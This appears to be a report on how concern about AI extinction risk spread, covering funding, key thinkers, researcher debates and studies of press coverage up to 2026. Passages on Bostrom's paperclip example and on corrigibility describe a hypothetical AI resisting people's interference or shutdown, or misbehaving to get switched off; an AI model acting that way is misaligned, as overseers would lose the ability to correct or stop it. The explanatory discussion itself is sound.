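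Readers who had spent a year learning to distrust their first reactions were perhaps more willing to consider a strange argument. But they had spent that year reading the man who made it, so their agreement was weaker evidence than that of someone who had reached the same view independently. A few people had, such as the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed dangers from AI at length in a 2004 book on catastrophes, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

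Large-scale funding came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Its adherents started mainly with questions such as which charities save the most lives. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, listed the long-term future, which included AI risk, as one of the movement's four areas of interest. If the future could contain trillions of people, a small reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth more than almost anything else a donor could buy. Many people reject this reasoning, and anyone who does will find the priority strange.

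The foundation Open Philanthropy accepted the idea and made AI a major priority in 2016, when it gave $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year and $3.75 million in 2017. OpenAI, which was building the technology, received $30 million in 2017, eight times as much as MIRI. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes a field with one donor until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

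The movement offered careers as well as grants. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* identifies four ways the community developed and passed on its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Researchers at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, note that the community's members then spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Someone who picked up the argument on a forum at twenty could be advising a government at thirty, so the idea had far more influence than the number of people who held it would suggest.

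### Respectability from 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller, which is surprising for a dry work of philosophy. He had been writing a book about all existential risks, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into its own file. Khatchadourian credits Bostrom more with applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academia than with inventing new ones.

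Bostrom's best-known illustration, which he introduced in 2003, is a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops people from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Even if the goal were to make exactly one million paperclips, the system could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly, so it would have a reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting them. The example relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If the thesis is true, people can't rely on a very intelligent machine to recognize that making paperclips doesn't justify killing them.

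"Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," Bostrom told Khatchadourian, adding that academics avoided it for fear of being mistaken for cranks themselves. He acknowledges in the book that many of its points are probably wrong. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit praised it, as did Bill Gates, and Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

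The book was one of several causes of the change. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, had raised the problem at a conference in 2013. In April 2014, months before the book came out, he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, warning that the long-term question was whether anyone could control AI at all. That October Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in December Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. The press eagerly reported both remarks. Neither man was an AI researcher, but both were so well established that being wrong about this would not have ruined their reputations.

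In the late 2000s Eric Horvitz, then president of the main association of AI researchers, gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California to discuss the social consequences of their work. David McAllester, who headed the panel on the long term, said he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years, but most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The panel worried that transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency, and recommended paying attention to nearer problems. Bart Selman, who helped organise the meeting, remembered the mood as "it's all academic".

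In January 2015 Tegmark's new organisation, the Future of Life Institute, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, legal scholars and people from the safety community. The participants listened to each other, although someone had advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk pledged $10 million for such research, and academics applied for the money. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the meeting the turning point when leading academics began to take up the risk.

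AI had improved enormously between the two meetings. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns, began to work from about 2010 thanks to cheap graphics processors and large collections of data. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that a machine able to describe a picture would need another round of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a system that could do it. Results like this came within a few years of famous people voicing concern, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the shift. The progress probably mattered more to researchers, who had heard the argument before and found it remote, while people outside the field would have been more likely to notice Hawking.

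Rees's views also shifted. He helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and in January 2015 he wrote that nobody knew where the boundary lay between what might happen with AI and what would remain science fiction.

### How AI researchers took it

David Krueger believes he was the second person ever to enter AI research largely because of the extinction risk. In late 2012 he took an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and decided that human-level AI was decades away instead of a century. He started a master's degree in 2013 at the University of Montreal, one of the best places for deep learning. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or wouldn't have thought about it. He recalls that mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what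 would happen after AI became superhuman, Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

After Bostrom's book came out, Krueger's colleagues were annoyed at what they saw as ignorant speculation. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, thought people had read too much science fiction, and he played down the danger on Canadian radio. When Bengio sent the research group an article criticising the Puerto Rico letter, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, and that the letter's research agenda lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. Sixty-six replies followed, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio once argued in person that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

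By 2016 people were mostly polite about the idea instead of mocking it. A paper on concrete safety problems and a workshop at a major conference had made the topic respectable. When Krueger told strangers that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. He compares their reaction to that of someone who meets a cult member and changes the subject. More than once he wrongly thought the idea was about to go mainstream.

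Krueger's account is one in which he turned out to be right, and some of the opposing arguments were better than he remembers. The researchers at Asilomar had asked whether intelligence can rise without limit, whether software alone could drive the rise without slow learning from experience, and whether a program could rewrite itself thoroughly without breaking. Nobody could answer those questions then. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", had considered the problem in a short paper decades earlier and concluded that it was too remote to think about productively.

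Most sceptics argued that advanced AI was far off. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said that AI was "eons away", and Andrew Ng compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. He also cited his own 2016 survey of researchers to show that experts were not alarmed. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's case never depended on superintelligence being near. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since one can believe that a danger is real and a century off. Expecting a long delay was still a sensible reason to work on something else, but later events contradicted that expectation more than any of the sceptics' other claims.

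Hinton already accepted much of the argument, but it didn't change his work. He told Bostrom in 2015 that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, that governments would use it to terrorise people, and that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Asked whether people could control such a system, he said that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, refused to join the debate because he saw it as religion expressed in technical terms.

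Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds by 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement on extinction that Krueger had initiated. Bengio later led the *International AI Safety Report*.

### What their habits cost them

The communities developed a vocabulary that was useful to them but hard for outsiders to follow. For example, a "corrigible" system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off, and such a system is difficult to design. Burden and colleagues describe the problem for a machine with a shutdown button that acts to maximise a score. If being switched off scores too little, the machine will resist. If it scores too much, the machine will misbehave so that someone presses the button. A score that leaves the machine indifferent encourages it to take big risks, because shutdown protects it from the bad outcomes. People who work on this problem need a word for it, but a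 journalist or civil servant who wanted to check the argument in 2015 would soon have met "corrigibility", "perverse instantiation" and "coherent extrapolated volition". Much of the debate was also taking place on blogs rather than in peer-reviewed journals.

They also came from a narrow part of society. The same people were on the mailing list, belonged to the institutes and wrote the main texts, and for years the money came from a few men who had grown rich in technology. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wore an ankle band with instructions for a company that would freeze his body after death, and two colleagues had also signed up. Wanting to be frozen has no bearing on whether a machine can be controlled, but most people judge an unfamiliar claim by who is making it, so details like these made Lanier's comparison with religion easy to believe.

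Isolation affected the quality of the community's thinking as well as its reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Criticism from hostile reviewers is often useful, even when it is unpleasant. Agreement among several hundred people who have read the same essays and socialize together is much weaker evidence than agreement among several hundred strangers. The community also developed separately from the researchers who study present-day harms such as biased software, some of whom saw talk of extinction as a distraction from people AI was already hurting.

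The early communities disagreed about whether to seek public attention. The case for publicity was that governments and universities won't act on a danger they haven't heard of. Krueger argued in the Montreal exchange that most people still thought of AI as science fiction, and that some distortion in the press was a minor drawback compared with the benefit of awareness. MIRI, by contrast, announced in April 2013 that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics, about a year before Bostrom's book on the subject became a bestseller. Bostrom feared that if the subject became popular, concern about jobs, privacy and driverless cars would "swallow up" concern for the long term.

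The more serious objection was that publicity could speed up the race. Explaining why superintelligence is dangerous requires explaining how powerful it would be, and some listeners will want to build it first. This seems to have happened. Shane Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, reportedly for half a billion dollars. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that December he and Musk backed the launch of OpenAI.

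Legg and Altman were already close to the subject, so keeping it out of the newspapers would hardly have stopped them from hearing about it. Google and IBM were also spending heavily on AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Silence about the risks would probably have delayed the race to build advanced AI only slightly, and the public would have found out later. But the warnings influenced who took part in the race, and several of the people who took them most seriously ended up running the companies building the technology.

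### "A few hundred people"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superintelligent systems at OpenAI, published a 165-page essay online called *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He claimed that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He expected AI that could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, superintelligence soon afterwards, and a government project to control it.

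If Aschenbrenner meant that only a few hundred people knew about the danger, he was wrong by a factor of many thousands. In April 2024, 15% of the Existential Risk Observatory's American respondents named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction. That is nearly 40 million adults if the sample was representative, and around 20 million if respondents were twice as likely as other Americans to think of AI. Kurzweil and Bostrom had both written bestsellers. In 2023, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States had set up institutes to study the subject. Aschenbrenner's essay also contained few secrets. Apart from San Francisco gossip, which was hard for other people to get, he said he had relied on public information, his own ideas and general knowledge of the field.

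The claim is more plausible if read narrowly, since very few people may have believed the whole forecast, including its dates and its trillion-dollar clusters of chips, and arranged their lives around it. No survey had counted them, so nobody can confirm or refute "a few hundred". Many of them knew each other. Aschenbrenner thanks Carl Shulman, who had been Yudkowsky's third gatekeeper in 2005, and Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy when it made AI a priority. The phrase "situational awareness" is misleading because it presents agreement with a forecast as knowledge of a fact, so an expert who had read everything and disagreed would count as unaware.

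Experts soon replied to Aschenbrenner's essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it for a general audience within three weeks. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's claims about imminent AI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Engineers in San Francisco could see the orders for chips and electricity before most people did, but they had no such advantage in predicting what governments would do.

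## How the press has covered AI and its dangers

Most Americans who now name AI as a possible cause of extinction probably came across the idea in the news, in a film, or through someone who had, since few people belong to transhumanist mailing lists or read 165-page essays about superintelligence. Researchers who tracked coverage of AI in newspapers and on news sites from 1986 to 2024 found that it grew greatly and was mostly favourable or neutral in tone. Only a small part of it was about extinction or loss of control.

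### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Bernard Cohen, who studied the press and foreign policy, wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The journalism professors McCombs and Shaw published a first test of this idea in 1972. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* compared the concerns of voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with the news they received during the 1968 presidential campaign.

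They interviewed 100 registered voters who had not firmly decided whom to support, and asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same few weeks they collected coverage from the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, the *New York Times*, two news magazines and the evening news on two television networks. They sorted the voters' answers and the news items into the same categories, and separated major news items from minor ones by length and position. A television story counted as major, for example, if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the first three.

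The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the emphasis in voters' answers was +0.967, and for minor items it was +0.979, where +1 is a perfect correlation. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the table of coverage lists only five main issues, from foreign policy to civil rights, and a high correlation can arise by chance more easily with five points than with fifty. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters simply absorbed the news about their own candidate. Among the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate, 18 of 24 comparisons showed a closer match with the news as a whole.

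McCombs and Shaw accept that their correlations alone don't prove who influenced whom. The newspapers may have shaped the voters' priorities, or editors may have printed what they knew readers cared about. Both may also have reacted to the same events, since a family with a son in Vietnam would have cared about the war regardless of the coverage. McCombs and Shaw still thought media influence was the most likely explanation, because few voters saw a candidate in person and because journalists and their audiences usually disagree about what makes good news. None of the nine sources came from Chapel Hill, so their editors were unlikely to be tailoring the news to voters there.

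Later research mostly supports them. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) judged the results of scores of studies to be mixed but favourable on the whole, often with signs of a causal effect, especially on issues that most people do not encounter directly. Two of the three had started the theory, so they were not neutral. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes independent Swedish work which found that heavily covered issues came to seem more important to the public over time, while issues with little coverage did not. It also reports the main objection, that people with hundreds of channels pick the ones that suit them, so a common agenda may no longer form.

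People who use AI at work can judge from experience what it might do to their jobs. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people who worry about it must depend much more on what others write and say. Agenda-setting research therefore gives more reason to expect the press to influence fear of extinction than fear of unemployment.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the longest detailed series on press coverage of AI. Horvitz is the computer scientist who had convened the Asilomar meeting. He and Fast collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million, and picked out the little over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant to AI and how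 optimistic it was, and marked which hopes or fears from a list it expressed.

Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a fear if at least one worker ticked that fear. They tested this rule on fears about military uses of AI and found that 81% of the paragraphs with at least one tick did express them. Requiring two ticks would have removed the mistakes but lost about two in five of the genuine cases. If the workers were equally accurate about loss of control, nearly a fifth of the paragraphs in that category don't belong there.

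The share of *Times* articles that discussed AI fell during the "AI winter" that began in 1987, a period of disappointment with the field, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they note that neural networks had begun to work well and that the Asilomar meeting had made the front page. A 2009 *Times* article, apparently that front-page story, described computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and as debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. The meeting was largely sceptical of this danger, but it helped to publicise it.

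Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled compared with the 1980s, but such mentions were still rare, with only 231 in three decades, or fewer than eight a year. The category was also broad enough to include robot takeovers like the one in the film *Ex Machina*. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, while worry about its effect on jobs rose sharply towards the end of the period. The subject labels that the newspaper attached to its AI articles also changed, with "space weapons" standing out in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s and "doomsday" after 2010.

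Fast and Horvitz use the newspaper as a measure of public opinion, which assumes much of what agenda-setting research tries to establish. To check this, they trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and used it to search posts from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit for mentions of loss of control. In a test, about 80% of the posts it flagged did mention it, and the trend on Reddit resembled the one in the *Times*. This is some evidence that interest was growing outside the newspaper. But Reddit's users were not typical of the public, and they might have picked up the idea from the *Times*, LessWrong or Elon Musk.

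Studies of other newspapers cover much the same period. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that business and technology were the main topics of AI coverage in five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) found that the tone became more critical over time in a sample that included the *Guardian* and the technology magazine *Wired*. The press could still have been mostly optimistic, because criticism can grow for years before it outweighs enthusiasm.

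### The months around ChatGPT

Many of these studies relied on the *New York Times*, which paywalls most of its articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) instead used 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. Its sample of 5,846 articles that mention AI covers the six months before and the six months after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

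The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Ryazanov and colleagues write in their abstract that attention rose tenfold, but in the body of the paper they give the increase as more than sixfold, which matches the averages (842 is 6.4 times 132). The lower figure must be right for the whole sample, since six months at 132 articles and six at 842 add up to 5,844, almost exactly the number they collected. "Tenfold" may come from the five Indian sites, whose coverage grew by about that much.

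Even 6.4 could be too high, because the researchers found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the release, which seems very few for such a large site, even if it had little interest in AI.

To measure talk of danger, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. For example, a sentence containing "warned" gets the label "warning", which has slots for who is warning and what they are warning about. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Most of the increase in number came from the growth in AI coverage overall, and much less came from the larger share of articles with these labels.

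The researchers then drew 200 sentences with a danger label from each half of the year, and two people independently judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. One judge found that AI was the source in 35% of the sentences from before the release and 64% of those from after it, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. These percentages apply only to sentences already selected for their vocabulary of risk, crime, weapons or deception, so they don't show that two thirds of AI news was about danger.

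Much of the rise came from practical misuse, such as cheating in school exams and more convincing email fraud. The rest came largely from unspecified threats, which went from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one judge's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. They account for roughly half of the increase on the first count and two fifths on the second. A phrase such as "the dangers of AI" may refer to extinction or to nothing in particular. People who read it often enough will learn that AI is dangerous without learning how. This may help explain why so many more Americans express concern about human survival when a pollster asks than name AI unprompted.

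While this coverage surged, the share of Americans who named AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey also rose, as agenda-setting would predict. However, huge numbers of people were also trying ChatGPT for themselves, and in March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. McCombs and Shaw's main argument for media influence, that hardly anyone in Chapel Hill had met candidates such as Richard Nixon, is weaker here because anyone with an internet connection could talk to a chatbot in 2023.

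*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 and found a mostly neutral to positive tone. Business stories were more positive, and stories about regulation and security were more reserved. About an eighth of the sample (3,076 items) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute companies' press releases, so journalists' own articles were probably less positive than the total suggests. A study of three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found them more critical of AI than earlier accounts of media hype had assumed.

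### How often the news mentions extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most direct count of the negative effects of AI reported in the press. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect, listed the effects and sorted them into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

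| Type of risk | Share of articles that report harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the AI articles in the collection. The figure is approximate. When Allaham and colleagues compared the model's sorting with their own on 1,060 examples, the model scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The existential category was one of the more reliable, with the model finding at least 70% of the cases the researchers had marked. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers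 from reading roughly three quarters of the articles they had meant to include.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, makes a common complaint about the press. She argues that journalists promote an "AI panic" by emphasizing extinction, which draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and pollution. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, acknowledges sensational stories about killer robots but concludes from the research that most coverage is positive and led by industry. The 27-country count supports him on the volume of coverage, since articles reporting societal harms were seven times as common as those reporting existential harms. Weiss-Blatt's case is stronger on the environment, which came up only about a quarter as often as extinction and loss of control.

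Counting articles may be the wrong measure, though. An article with one sentence about extinction near the end adds as much to the 7.2% as a front-page story with a picture of the Terminator, but readers are much more likely to remember the front-page story. McCombs and Shaw allowed for length and position in 1968. A similar measure of AI coverage would test Weiss-Blatt's claim more fairly.

Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish opinion pieces about AI put more emphasis on near-term problems from 2022 onwards, the year ChatGPT was released. They read opinion pieces in leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 74 that were really about AI, and separated concrete problems that could arise soon from hypothetical or existential ones. With so few articles over more than twenty years, a few prolific writers could have produced the pattern.

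More recent research does not yet cover the rise in public awareness. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) lists "AI versus human" as one of six main narratives in English and Spanish news, but the articles it covers also end in 2024. A count of articles about extinction published from late 2025 to the summer of 2026 would show whether press coverage of the danger increased before more people began to name it.

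### Countries and political leanings

The AI harms that the press covers vary by country and region. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 9.0% of European articles about harm and a similar share of Middle Eastern ones, and were least common in African articles. A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared coverage in six countries using 12,385 articles about harm. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use appeared in about 38% of Australian and British articles, the highest shares, and in 31.1% of American articles, the lowest.

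The researchers suggest that South Africa's history and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why outlets there paid more attention to discrimination and toxic content. That is plausible, but the count doesn't test it. The study also included only English-language articles, so the Israeli figures, for example, describe a part of the country's press that many Israelis don't read.

Coverage in American outlets also differed by political leaning, as rated by Media Bias Fact Check, a website that grades news sources from left to right.

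| Harm reported by US outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination by AI than left-leaning outlets did, but the two groups often described different victims. Many of the articles in right-leaning outlets were about bias against conservatives, such as chatbots that favour left-wing newspapers, or an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down Black applicants and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after facial recognition misidentified her.

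A similar split appeared in articles about the safety of AI systems. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets focused on weak products, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. They based this on reading examples and gave no percentages. In the 27-country study, which counted them, existential risks were also more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

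Their readers do not seem to have followed. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. If readers simply adopted the worries in the news they read, one would expect the reverse. The comparison is loose, because the articles are at least two years older than the poll and only about 460 of the American ones came from right-leaning outlets. Still, it fits Cohen's remark that the press is better at drawing people's attention to a subject than at shaping their opinion of it. Some Republicans may have read about extinction several times and dismissed the risk, perhaps because the articles dismissed it too.

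Coverage of AI differed along political lines before ChatGPT. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets in 2018 and found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination.

### Whom journalists quote

The same British study shows why good news about AI was so common. Nearly 60% of the articles started from an industry product, announcement or initiative. One third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen describes similar findings in Canada, where reporters covered AI mainly as business news and critics got little space. A review of 30 studies also found that most coverage judged AI favourably and looked at it in economic terms.

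A company launching a product gives reporters a date, a picture and a spokesperson. The possibility that people might lose control of some future AI system comes with none of these, so reporters who want to write about it usually have to wait until something goes wrong or someone well known gives a warning. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found a cautious tone overall but a more positive one in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The choice of sources may have caused the difference, or reporters may simply not seek out critics when they cover minor products that nobody objects to.

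Journalists looking for independent experts tend to call the same ones. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined which AI scholars appear in American and British news. It covered the 300 scholars most cited by other researchers, and the ten the press mentioned most often accounted for 70% of all mentions, according to the Institute's announcement, as quoted by ICT in Education. Ryazanov and colleagues add that the press favoured scholars with ties to industry and that only 6% of the sample were women.

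When so few people speak for a field, press coverage can change quickly if one or two of them change their minds. For years, a reporter who asked a leading deep-learning researcher about human extinction was likely to hear that it was science fiction. After Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to share the worry, reporters who asked them the same question heard a warning. Nobody has measured how much of the new coverage their change of mind explains, but it would have had far less effect if journalists had been quoting 300 scholars equally.

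Nguyen and Hekman found that a few "alpha journalists" wrote a disproportionate share of the articles in the four outlets they studied. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles over eleven years, or about one in fifteen. Companies probably find it harder to impress a specialist like him than a reporter who rarely covers AI, but a specialist's judgement about whether human extinction is a serious subject will reach many readers.

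Politicians were less prominent, at least in Sweden, where they wrote 14 of the 74 opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues studied. Academics wrote 31 and people from companies wrote 15. On the popular English-language sites, quotations and references to leaders such as chief executives and heads of government became more common after ChatGPT's release, as did warnings. Relying on industry sources did not necessarily keep warnings out of the coverage, since by 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

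## Products, warnings and accidents that raised attention

People usually start thinking about the dangers of advanced AI because they have tried a product, someone they respect has warned them, or something has gone wrong. Since late 2022 all three have happened, sometimes within days of each other. Most polls are months apart, so it is easy to credit the wrong event for a change in opinion.

### A product anyone could try

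OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it became the fastest-growing application of all time, according to BusinessWorld. The argument about losing control of AI assumes that machines can do intellectual work. Until then most people had to take this on trust, but now they could test it themselves. Someone who had watched a chatbot write a passable school essay might still reject the rest of the argument, but would find it harder to doubt that machines could do some intellectual work.

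Weekly measures show the timing most clearly. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that the number of tweets about AI was steady until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly, as did Google searches for AI in the United States and worldwide. Ryazanov and colleagues found the same pattern in the number of news articles. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted headlines and linked their growth up to March 2023 to further launches. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing in early February, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google released its chatbot Bard. The rise in attention was therefore triggered by about four months of new products, each of which gave reporters something to write about.

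Searches and tweets measure curiosity much better than worry. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, report that ChatGPT accounted for over 90% of Google searches for major language models between June 2023 and June 2024. Many of those searchers probably just wanted to open the chatbot. On Twitter, the words most typical of AI tweets after ChatGPT's launch included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange, so some of the growth in AI tweets apparently came from people talking about cryptocurrencies.

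Attempts to connect searches with opinion have had little success. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined American searches for 20 AI terms into one index and compared it with the share of people who told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation was 0.57, but the comparison used only three dates, and with so few, chance alone gives a correlation at least that strong about six times in ten. Search counts can also jump for no apparent reason. Google's figures for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. The European Commission opened a consultation on AI rules the day after the jump, but that hardly explains the sudden drop. A change in how Google counts searches, or automated searching, seems at least as likely a cause as a burst of public interest.

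Opinion moved later than searches. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The 2022 round took place in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the launch had no immediate effect on this measure. Concern jumped in the following months, when people had used the chatbots and read the first prominent warnings. It then stayed level for three years and was again at 52% in June 2026.

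Meanwhile, users came to treat ChatGPT as an everyday consumer product, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a Reddit forum. Gallup found that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved gradually for two years, then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026.

By using AI, people also learn about dangers they can encounter themselves. On the Reddit forum, posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, nearly a year before the model's behaviour became a public issue. Users can notice that they have grown too fond of a chatbot, but using one won't show them whether people could control a far more capable system.

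### Warnings from people with standing

Most people cannot check the argument about misaligned goals, so they look at who is making it and what that person stands to lose. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 30,000 people signed it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) calls the signers experts, but anyone could sign online, and most of the letter's influence came from a few well-known signers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

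Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk of AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He told the *New York Times* that he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. His warning changed other people's minds, but some of that effect was due to the technology itself, because progress in AI had prompted him to speak. He was also hard to dismiss because he had spent his career developing the technology and had given up a post to talk about its risk.

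At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, published the one-sentence statement that David Krueger had initiated. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no proposals, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. The heads of the leading AI companies were among those who signed. It was also short enough to quote word for word in a speech, as Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, did that September.

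The polls show little lasting effect on the public. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. On 20 November, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 people the same question, and 43% were. Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and an international summit all happened between the two polls. The margin of error on the change is about 2.3 points, so concern had probably fallen slightly. A year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs.

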